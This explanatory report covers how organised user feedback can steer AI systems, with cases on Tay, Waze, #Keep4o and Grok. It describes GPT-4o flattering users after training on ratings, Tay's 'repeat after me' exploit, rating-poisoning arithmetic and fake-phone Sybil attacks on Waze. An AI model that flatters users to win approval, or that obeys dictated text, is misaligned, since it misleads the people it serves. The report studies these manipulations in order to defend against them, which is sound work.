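# Organised user feedback and the steering of AI systems that learn from it

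## How user feedback changes an AI system

User feedback is anything users do that a developer treats as a judgment of an AI system's output. The best-known form is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating of a chatbot's answer, but feedback also includes written complaints, corrections typed into a conversation, and decisions to accept or reject suggestions. Developers collect it because a system with millions of users gets questions that nobody tested beforehand, and they use it to change the system for everyone. Users can therefore coordinate their feedback to try to steer the answers everyone gets, whether to get a real fault fixed or to do damage.

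Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit, the chatbot answers with the law of the wrong country, and the tenant presses thumbs-down. Depending on the developer, the click may become training data, count against a version being tested, or lead a member of staff to read the complaint and change something by hand.

### Into the training data

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a help page for ChatGPT users, says that when a user gives a rating, the company can train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training.

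No developer can ask users about every answer a model might give, so developers build a stand-in for them. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how well people would rate a new answer. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on these methods, describes the standard kind. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, where a person has picked the better one, and it gives each answer a score, written *r*. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

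$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that users will pick each one 50% of the time. Suppose answer A states the deposit law correctly, answer B states it wrongly, and users pick A in 75 comparisons out of 100. Training adjusts the scores until the prediction matches those choices, which happens when A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's. Then a group that has agreed to pick B adds sixty more comparisons. B now leads 85 to 75, and the best-fitting score for B is about 0.13 higher than A's. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score answers to many different questions, so it never fits one pair this exactly, and what it learns from one question also affects how it scores answers to others.

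The next step is preference tuning, in which the developer trains the language model (the program that writes the answers) to make approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update shifts the model towards the higher-rated ones. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the preference data, as Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. For Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) also used a simpler filter, described in *CharacterFlywheel*. They generated several candidate answers to a prompt, kept the one with the top reward score if it cleared a threshold, and trained on it. In the deposit example, this filter would favour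 B every time both answers were among the candidates, even though raters split only 53 to 47.

Developers can also use feedback on a single answer, such as a thumbs-down, without a second answer to compare it with. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether an answer from Meta's assistant would receive a heart reaction. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages did. At that rate, a million answers yield a thousand reactions, and if 500 people agreed to add one reaction each, they would supply a third of the new total.

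An outsider can't easily know how much weight the tenant's click carries. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that professional workforces still produce the preference datasets for the most popular models, and that some applications train on their users' choices while others use them only to compare models. Nie and colleagues likewise took their main reward signal from trained annotators, because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Even a minor signal can matter. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as one more reward signal in an April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. The cycle from click to new version can take months, though the coding tool Cursor has cut it to hours.

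### Into a release decision

Developers usually test a new version on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. In an A/B test, they randomly assign users to the current version or the candidate and compare how the two groups respond. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic for a week and compared how many people engaged with the chatbots and how much.

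Here the tenant's thumbs-down counts against whichever version gave the answer, but it isn't used to train the model. If the candidate version's ratings are bad enough, it may not be released. Random assignment gives some protection against crude campaigns, because a group whose members mark everything down will lower both versions' ratings by about the same amount. To change the result, the members would have to work out which version they had and vote accordingly, which is not hard when the change is visible, such as a new tone of voice.

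Developers can also use past ratings to reject a new version before any user has tried it. Han and colleagues suggest screening candidates with their model of heart reactions to earlier versions, alongside separate checks for safety and accuracy.

### Into a decision by staff

Staff can act on complaints without retraining the model. They can edit the product's default settings or its system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before every conversation. Either edit takes minutes.

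Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, gives an unusually full account of such decisions. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had complained that it sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Users then reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to switch back, but most users stayed on medium. After hearing from more customers, it restored the higher default on April 7 anyway. The complaints also led engineers to test the effect of removing individual lines from the system prompt. One line limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. In one evaluation, including that line lowered performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

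In the dispute over the default, most users had left the setting alone, which a developer could have read as consent, while a presumably smaller number objected. Anthropic sided with the objectors. That was probably right, since people leave defaults alone for many reasons, but someone had to make that judgement, and a count of users would have supported the opposite decision.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

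Explicit feedback is feedback that users give on purpose, such as the tenant's button press, ratings, written comments and complaints. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer treats as a judgement, though the user may not have meant it as one, such as accepting a suggested line of code, rewording a question or leaving. Nie and colleagues counted it as a good sign if a user continued chatting within ten minutes of an answer. They experimented with five signals, including emoji reactions and written comments, but found only two reliable enough for selecting training examples: continuing the chat and giving a thumbs-up.

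Implicit feedback is far more plentiful than explicit feedback, but it is harder to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations message by message and found that more than half of users' later messages contained some feedback on the previous answer. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. In one of their two datasets, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get a model to break its own rules, with the user encouraging it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which has a model score users' reactions, tells the scorer not to treat silence, sarcasm or thanks for the effort as clear verdicts. Silence is ambiguous because a tenant who closes the chat window may have found the answer or may have given up.

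A correction can also be right for one person but wrong as a general rule. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. They used a model to sort real corrections, and it classified 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

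### Why developers and affected people want the channel

Although user feedback is noisy, users catch faults that testers miss. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues from case studies that ordinary users detect harmful behaviour that formal audits struggle to find, because users draw on knowledge from their own lives. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) points out that some behaviour arises, or looks harmful, only in situations that auditors did not think of. For example, a tenant would know at once that a chatbot's answer was about the wrong country, but a tester reading the same fluent answer might not notice.

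Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much such objections help. They took 1,000 real cases in which a user had objected to an answer, and asked a large and a small model to improve the answer with and without seeing the objection. The large model solved the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the objection and 70% when it did not, compared with 53% and 26% for the small model. These figures are rough, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automated scoring on real conversations. But seeing the objection also helped in a second experiment with planted errors, where the checkers agreed well with the scoring. An AI judge was a poor substitute for the user. In the real cases that the large model had solved only when it saw the objection, the judge preferred the corrected answer just 34% of the time.

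People affected by a system's behaviour, whether or not they rate it, have a further reason to want a feedback channel. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people accept decisions when they can question them, get an impartial review within a set time, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. A thumbs-down button offers little of this. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed a non-representative sample of 526 ChatGPT users. Of the 152 who had submitted written comments, only 11.2% reported any follow-up from OpenAI. The interface collects feedback from one person at a time and discourages joint feedback. It also excludes people who are not users, such as a tenant whose landlord had the chatbot draft a letter refusing to return the deposit.

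People who want redress have good reason to organise. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) argues that harms such as discrimination affect people collectively, and that coordinated challenges let them pool resources they lack individually. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) treats collective contestation, in which people join with others to turn a personal problem into a public one, as an ordinary counterpart to the individual appeal. On this view, coordination does not make a complaint less legitimate.

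### Capture and the kinds of agreement

An organised group is a set of people who agree on what feedback to give, or one person acting through many accounts. A group captures an AI system when it changes how the system treats everyone by more than the group's share of affected people or the merits of its complaint would justify. For example, a landlords' association that makes up 1% of the people a chatbot affects would capture it by getting it to tell tenants everywhere that deposits are rarely worth disputing. Tenants in one small country might also make up 1%, but getting the chatbot to state their law correctly would not be capture, because they are right and the correction leaves no one else worse off.

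The share that matters is the share of the people affected, which can differ a good deal from the share of the people who rate. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, so ratings can lean towards enthusiasts even without an organised campaign.

A hundred thumbs-downs on the deposit answer could come about in different ways. A hundred tenants may each have noticed the mistake independently, in which case their agreement is strong evidence. A tenants' union may instead have asked its members to try the question and rate the answer. These are still a hundred real people with a stake in the matter, but their ratings have a common cause, and a developer who counts them as separate discoveries will overestimate how often users run into the problem. Or one person may be running a hundred fake accounts, known in the security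 literature as Sybil accounts, in which case the ratings amount to a single opinion.

Whether feedback is true is a separate question from whether it is organised or comes from real users. Union members who tried the question and got the wrong law are organised and sincere. But if the union tells them to mark down every answer about housing, whether or not they have read it, their ratings are false even though the members and their grievance are real. A lone user can also lie, and a fake account can carry an accurate report from someone who found a real fault and had lost hope that one complaint would get attention.

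Users harmed by an AI system can be hard to distinguish from an organised group, because both can appear in the data as a few accounts, out of step with the majority, complaining about the same narrow thing at about the same time. In August 2025 a fault at Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for one of its models to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, the company's evaluations did not pick up the problem, and engineers opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become frequent and persistent. Discounting small clusters of unusual complaints would have meant ignoring these early reports, while acting on such clusters would have helped the affected users sooner but also let any few hundred people influence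 the system by agreeing to complain in similar words. Privacy protections can make the two groups even harder to separate. Anthropic removes user IDs from ratings before using them, as *Is my data used for model training?* explains for its business products, and an analyst with only those records would struggle to tell whether a hundred ratings came from a hundred people or from one. Changing how readily the system responds to feedback helps or hurts both groups together, so a developer who wants to treat them differently needs information from outside the ratings, starting with whether the complaint is true.

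## Microsoft's Tay in 2016: what happened and what it shows

Tay is the best-known case of users organising to make an AI system misbehave. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. There is good evidence that a group organised to abuse Tay but much less evidence that Tay learned anything from them, although writers on AI still cite it as proof that people can teach a system to be hateful just by talking to it.

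### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft gave Tay the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24 and let people chat with it on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Microsoft built Tay on the technology behind XiaoIce, its chatbot with 20 million registered users in China, and trained it partly on the banter of improvisational comedians. Tay's Twitter profile promoted it as a bot that got smarter as people talked to it, AFP reported in *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016).

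Word soon reached /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, published a timeline on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) that puts the first thread about Tay at 11 a.m. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, puts it at about 2 p.m. Eastern time, which agrees if Thomas was using Pacific time. The site counts 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots. For almost six hours, these users goaded Tay more or less at random. At about 4:50 p.m., a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would post whatever someone told it to "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions and a demonstration on /pol/.

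Tay signed off shortly after midnight. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute. Microsoft had started deleting the worst of them and blocking users who had prompted them.

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. It first called Tay a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016). In a later statement, quoted in Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On March 25 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had built filters and stress-tested Tay, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft did not say what the vulnerability was, as TNW pointed out in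 *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016).

### "Repeat after me"

Accounts of Tay usually say that users trained it to be racist. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) describes people deliberately posting racist phrases to train it. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) attributes Tay's behaviour to a lack of safeguards, including safeguards against data poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from). Retellings can be imprecise. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations* includes among its examples a tweet about smoking cannabis in front of the police, but according to Wikipedia's *Tay (bot)* (2020), Tay posted that a week later, when Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing.

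Users could make Tay post a slur without any training, by telling it to repeat one. The Verge, in *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of this kind. Davi Ottenheimer, in *Repeat After Me* (2016) on the blog flyingpenguin, reported that dictation was almost always the cause in the tens of thousands of tweets analysed. Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample, so outsiders can't check that claim. Ottenheimer also noticed that users took screenshots of only the last step, which made Tay appear to have come up with the words itself. This problem affects most of the surviving evidence. Microsoft deleted the original tweets and declined to confirm to Quartz that any particular tweet was genuine.

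Thomas argued that a programmer had written the repeat command as a fixed rule, probably for testing, and that Microsoft should have removed it before launch. Thomas reasoned that a system that had learned to chat wouldn't also have learned to obey orders. Tay did seem to have other fixed rules, such as stock replies about Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world.

In a second post, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas traced the command to ALICE, an older open-source chatbot that runs on written rules, but the match is poor. A public copy of ALICE's rules does have an entry for "repeat after me", but the scripted reply tells the user to stop playing word games. When Thomas tried the phrase on a live version, ALICE answered with three dots, and only "repeat this" made it repeat anything. Microsoft may have adapted an old rule or written its own. Thomas had no access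 to the code and acknowledged that the first post's claims were extrapolations, but Ottenheimer still called the analysis "scientific proof". According to Wikipedia's article in 2020, it was still not publicly known whether the command was built in or learned. A built-in rule seems much more likely, since the command worked on the first day for people who had not taught Tay to follow it.

What happened to the dictated text afterwards matters more. If Tay stored the text and used it in replies to other people, then dictating to Tay also taught it. Thomas originally wrote that this had happened, then withdrew the claim after searching and finding no evidence that Tay had reused any of the text. If it never did, getting Tay to post slurs in public was harmful vandalism but not capture, because it didn't change how Tay answered anyone else.

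### Replies that nobody dictated

Users' requests that Tay repeat their words can't explain every offensive tweet. During an otherwise dull conversation, someone asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) describes how its reporter teased Tay for dodging a question about pop singers and got back a tweet about rape. Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* (2016) likewise attributed some, but not all, of the offensive tweets to requests to repeat.

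IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) gives the Gervais reply as its example of Tay absorbing language from trolls and repeating it unprompted. But Tay could have picked up that language before launch. Smerity argued in *TayAndYou* that Tay's training data was already toxic and that Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all. One of Tay's wittier replies was a copy of a reply from a month earlier. Smerity expected most of the tweets that got attention to be near-copies too, which is plausible, though one example doesn't establish it. Thomas thought the program had produced the Gervais reply by stringing together words that often occur near each other, as chatbots of the time tended to do.

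The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and had also tweeted "i love feminism now". If a campaign had been changing what Tay had learned, it should have moved Tay in one direction. The mixture looks more like a program drawing on a large stock of other people's sentences. Microsoft's staff may also have begun editing Tay's tweets during the day. According to Wikipedia, Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post suspected this because Tay gave several people almost the same reply condemning Gamergate.

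Showing that Tay learned from its users would require comparing its answers to the same questions before and after the campaign, or checking whether a phrase introduced by the trolls later appeared in its replies to unconnected people. The press reports include neither test. Thomas quotes the developer of a different chatbot, who wrote on Hacker News that it had become racist a day or two after launch. The developer checked the logs and traced the change to one vitriolic user. After a few months of talking to other people, the bot was much less racist, though it still relapsed from time to time. This is an anecdote from a pseudonymous commenter, but the developer could check the logs, whereas Microsoft has never published Tay's.

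### What "learning" could have meant

The strongest reason to think Tay learned from its users is that Microsoft said it would. But "learn" could mean several things, which would have given trolls very different amounts of power over Tay.

Tay may have adapted to each user separately. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. If it did, a troll who spent an hour feeding Tay slurs would mostly have affected Tay's replies to that troll.

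Tay may instead have added new conversations to a shared collection of possible replies. Neff and Nagy describe both XiaoIce and Tay as searching stored conversations and using them to rank possible answers. If Tay's collection grew during the day, Tay could have sent a troll's message to a stranger soon afterwards, without any retraining. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, called it a search engine and said it was not AI.

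Microsoft may instead have retrained the underlying model on the day's conversations, which would be the closest parallel to how developers now train on feedback. Microsoft has not said publicly that it did so within those 16 hours. According to a reporter quoted by flyingpenguin, a spokeswoman said that whatever Tay learned would be used to "inform future products", which suggests that some of the learning was to happen later and in other systems.

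Microsoft never published what it updated or when, so it's impossible to tell from the public evidence which of these happened. Its later statements fit the repeat command at least as well as they fit learning. A command that lets anyone dictate a tweet is a "vulnerability" in the ordinary sense, and using it is a way to "abuse Tay's commenting skills".

Academic studies of Tay haven't filled the gap. In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) treat Tay as learning software, which they define as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. They argue that such software is always vulnerable in this way because its developers can't be confident how it will behave. Anyone who exposes it to the public, they conclude, therefore has an extra duty of care. That may well be right, but they rely on Lee's post and press reports for the premise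 that Tay was changing as it ran.

Neff and Nagy analysed 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found that people saw it either as a victim of human nastiness or as a threat. They say they aren't trying to explain how Tay became antisocial, but they point out that functionally similar code worked well in China, in the chatbot XiaoIce, and went wrong on American social media. This suggests that the users made the difference. The users surely mattered, but XiaoIce also worked in another language and on less public networks, and it may not have had a repeat command.

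### What the group could do

Tay is better evidence about how groups behave. The people on /pol/ needed no leader, money or technical knowledge, and one user's useful discovery reached the whole board in five minutes. Nobody knows how many people took part. A thread with 315 replies may have had far fewer authors, and other people probably copied the trick after seeing it on Twitter.

Tay also rewarded its abusers quickly, because it replied in public and they could show each other screenshots of every success. Miller and colleagues argue that if Microsoft's staff had reviewed tweets before they went out, the attackers would not have known whether they had corrupted Tay and would have lost their public platform. At 100 tweets a minute and five seconds a tweet, this would have taken eight or nine people reading without a break. Microsoft could have afforded that for a one-day experiment, but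 it would be impractical for a chatbot with millions of users. Miller and colleagues also suggest that Tay should have assessed the credibility of the people writing to it, and later researchers have tested ways of separating trolls from helpful users.

People who rate a chatbot's answers today get no such reward. They may wait months for a new version, and even then they can't easily tell whether their ratings affected it. A group that enjoyed an afternoon of baiting Tay might not have kept up a campaign of thumbs-downs for a month, so Tay is weak evidence of whether groups would organise as readily to influence a system that learns more slowly. Groups with a more serious purpose, such as a commercial interest or a grievance, might be more patient.

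People other than trolls also tried to influence Tay that day. The game developer Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, posted a screenshot and blamed its designers for not asking how someone could use it to hurt people. Other users complained that Microsoft appeared to be editing Tay and used the hashtag #JusticeForTay to demand that the company stop. Miller and colleagues note that Microsoft may have taken Tay offline because of the tweets themselves or the public objections to them. If the objections were the reason, the feedback that had the clearest effect on Tay came from people who wanted the abuse to stop, and it worked because staff read it and decided to take Tay offline.

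## Later campaigns: Waze, GPT-4o and Grok

The people who baited Tay mostly did it for fun. Homeowners who filed false reports with the navigation app Waze wanted less traffic on their streets. ChatGPT users who protested the removal of GPT-4o wanted it back, and users who complained that the chatbot Grok was too "woke" wanted different answers. None of these three groups is known to have made progress by corrupting training data. The homeowners tried to change the live data that Waze uses to choose routes, and the ChatGPT and Grok users put pressure on executives, who could change the product within days.

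### Waze, 2014 to 2016

Waze, which Google bought in 2013, measures traffic from the movement of its users' phones and steers drivers around delays. Users can also report accidents, closures and police, and drivers who pass the spot can thank the reporter or mark the report "not there". These reports describe roads rather than rate the app, but they can change other drivers' directions within minutes.

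By 2014, commuters avoiding the 405 freeway in Los Angeles were filling the narrow streets of Sherman Oaks. Some residents said they would report phony crashes to Waze to keep them away, but the traffic stayed. It's unclear how many residents did so. Rogers (2014, *People finding their 'waze' to once-hidden streets*) found nobody who would admit to it, though most of the angry residents interviewed said they had heard of someone who had. Gizmodo couldn't find a culprit either (*Is It Really Possible To Trick Waze*).

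The Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again* describes the best-documented false reporter, Timothy Connor, a water engineer in Takoma Park, Maryland. His street had gained several hundred cars an hour during a long road repair nearby. Connor complained to the town's public works and police departments, neighbours put up "No Through Traffic" signs, and their councilman phoned Google and flagged the official detour through the apps' feedback feature. When none of this worked, Connor copied the Californians and reported a wreck, a speed trap or some other blockage every rush hour. "It didn't do much," he said, and within two weeks Waze had removed him from the app.

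The security expert Bruce Schneier reposted part of the story under the heading "data poisoning" (Schneier (2016), in *Waze Data Poisoning*). The heading describes the method accurately, since the reports were false, but it leaves out the honest complaints that Connor and the councilman had tried first.

Waze's spokeswoman, Julie Mossler, said the app couldn't be outsmarted. Most of its data comes from phones whose owners report nothing, so if ten homeowners reported a fake crash, the next ten drivers to pass at normal speed would cancel out their reports. Waze also counts a phone only if it is moving with the traffic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* (2015), Waze gave more weight to experienced users than to "an irate homeowner who just installed the app". Connor's experience is consistent with these accounts of how Waze handled false reports.

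But the defence depends on honest drivers outnumbering false ones. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues wrote software that posed as phones travelling along a road, and tested it on empty roads in the small hours to avoid misleading anyone. One fake phone could report an accident anywhere, and the report stayed on the map for about half an hour unless two drivers in a row marked it "not there". A second fake phone could prevent its removal by thanking the first between those two marks. On a road with no other Waze users, one slow fake car could create a traffic jam on the map.

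If real drivers are present, the fake cars have to outvote them. The researchers sent groups of slow and fast fake cars past the same point and inferred a rule that accurately predicted the speed Waze would show:

$$S_{\text{Waze}} = \frac{S_{\text{maj}}\cdot\max(N_s,N_f)+S_{\text{avg}}\cdot\min(N_s,N_f)}{N_s+N_f}$$

Here $N_s$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of slow and fast cars, $S_{\text{maj}}$ is the speed of the larger group, and $S_{\text{avg}}$ is the ordinary average speed of all the cars. Suppose three real drivers go down a residential street at 20 mph and two fake cars go down it at 5 mph. The ordinary average is 14 mph, but the rule gives 17.6 mph, which is above the 15 mph at which Waze marked such streets as congested. With three fake cars and two real ones, the rule gives 7.4 mph. Giving extra weight to the majority's speed makes it harder for a minority of fake cars to fool the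 app, but easier for a majority to do so.

Mossler was probably right about ten homeowners facing a stream of commuters, but wrong that nobody could fool the app. Wang and colleagues could run thousands of fake phones on one laptop. In April 2016, in a statement quoted by the broadcaster KRMG, Waze said it had added safeguards within a day. Splinter's *The trick that let hackers keep tracking Waze users* reports that the team later filled the app with fake cars again. There's no sign that any homeowner tried this, which would have taken skills most people don't have.

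The researchers also proposed a defence in which phones that pass close to each other exchange a record of the meeting. Fake phones can't physically meet anyone, so they would form a cluster with few links to real ones. In simulations, someone running 1,000 fake phones needed at least 500 real devices on the roads to make the check no better than guessing. This would make it expensive for one person to pose as a crowd, but it wouldn't stop fifty neighbours from sending false reports from their own phones or help an honest complaint get heard.

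Los Angeles officials had no more success than Connor's councilman. The city found more than 900 cars an hour on Sherman Oaks streets barely 20 feet wide, according to the Daily News' *Sherman Oaks residents blame Waze navigation app for clogging streets* (2017). Its transport department asked Waze to keep traffic off side streets, but a senior engineer said not much had happened: "They are out of our jurisdiction, and they can do whatever they want." Waze replied that public roads are for everyone.

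Changing the road worked better than asking. When Portland, Oregon, put barrels on a street redesigned for cyclists, the apps soon stopped sending cars there. In 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, banned nonresidents from using some of its streets as shortcuts, and the apps showed those streets as off-limits to them. A judge then struck down the ban because the town had not got the state's permission, according to the Associated Press' *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*. CBS News reported that the judge also told the town to notify the app companies. This approach was slow and needed a government's help, but it gave excluded drivers a chance to object.

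The residents had a real grievance, because Waze sent traffic down their streets whether or not they used the app, and its feedback feature had failed at least some of them. But they should not necessarily have got their way, because the cars they diverted would have gone down somebody else's street. The president of the Sherman Oaks Homeowners Association admitted to Rogers that he used the app on his way to work to find shortcuts through the neighbourhood on the other side of the hill.

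### #Keep4o, 2025 to 2026

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that April because the model flattered users, but many people liked its warmth or had built their work around it. A Reddit post accusing the company of a bait-and-switch got 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that complaints also filled a Reddit question-and-answer session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that some commenters said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

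OpenAI gave in within days and let paying users turn GPT-4o back on in their settings, while GPT-5 remained the default. Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on, and that usage would guide how long GPT-4o stayed available.

The protesters were plainly affected, but it's hard to tell how many there were. Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, collected every public English-language post on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. There were 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. The ten most active accounts wrote 28.1% of them, and more than half of the accounts posted once. Many people protested elsewhere or without the hashtag, so 381 is not the size of the movement, but a few hundred accounts were enough to keep the hashtag busy.

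About 40% of the posts were replies, and of those replies, 38.6% went to Altman and another 10% to OpenAI's account. A reply to Altman at least had a chance of being read by someone who could reverse the decision, while a thumbs-down would have been one of millions.

Lai and a second coder found signs of emotional attachment to GPT-4o in about 27% of posts and practical dependence on it in about 13%. Lai then tested whether people who felt they had lost a choice were more likely to talk about rights. Of the 31 posts with words describing coercion, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% also contained the language of rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Lai treats this as suggestive, because 31 posts is a small sample and the study can't establish cause.

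The campaign's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) cites Lai as proof that users are twice as likely to join the resistance when OpenAI violates their agency. Lai's study can't show who joins, because everyone in it was already posting under the hashtag.

By then the campaign was fighting a second removal. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI also said that feedback from the people who had wanted GPT-4o back had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, through changes to the models' personality, more help with creative ideas, and controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

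This time the protesters were better organised. In the press release, they demanded continued access, an apology and the publication of GPT-4o's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which others could use to run it). They had collected more than 1,000 testimonials and surveyed 604 people, and they threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions on February 13. OpenAI retired the model that day as planned.

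The campaign called the 0.1% figure misleading because most of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users had free accounts and couldn't choose GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't specify in its notice which users it counted. If it counted all 800 million, 0.1% would be about 800,000 people a day, and they would be a much larger share of the paying users who could choose the model. The campaign also says that OpenAI had been diverting some GPT-4o conversations to another model since September 2025, which might have discouraged people from using it. When a company relies on usage figures to decide whether to keep a model, those figures partly reflect its own choices about who can use the model and how easily they can find it. Still, even after a generous correction, GPT-4o's remaining users would be a small minority, and keeping an old model running costs money.

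The first protest succeeded because OpenAI had taken GPT-4o from everyone at once in August, including people who cared mainly about their work, and its replacement had started badly. By January, users had had months to try newer models, and those who still wanted GPT-4o were probably the most attached to it. The second protest was better organised, but it failed because the group was smaller and OpenAI had already made the concessions it was willing to make.

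Some of the users who lost GPT-4o tried to recreate it for themselves, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that other supporters were still asking for the weights as OpenAI prepared to shut off the oldest version available to developers. In their latest proposal, they asked for the finished model but not its training data or methods, so that OpenAI wouldn't have to keep running it.

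Restoring GPT-4o as an option left everyone else's default alone, so it was not capture. The changes to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are harder to judge. If a vocal minority's taste for warmth made those models warmer for everyone, it also affected people who wanted a blunter assistant or were vulnerable to flattery. OpenAI's tone controls reduce the problem, though many people will never use them. The campaigners were still dissatisfied, and said in their press release that users found GPT-5.1 colder than GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that the company retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o.

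### Grok, 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on X, the social network Musk also owns. Users often criticise its answers there, and Musk sometimes responds personally.

In June 2025 a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By July 6, xAI had added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to give "politically incorrect" answers. Grok then said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. This account comes from a New York Times investigation, as reported in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

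The New York Times also tested whether such changes added up to a political shift. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The updates had moved answers to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these prompts, gave more neutral answers.

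The reporters could recreate much of the change by swapping one set of written instructions for another. This is good evidence that someone at xAI could have changed Grok's answers by editing a few sentences, without thousands of ratings to shift its training data. The leftward answers suggest that this method is fast but imprecise, and that it did not give Musk or the people complaining everything they wanted. In early July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that the next update moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and that xAI also reversed that update within days.

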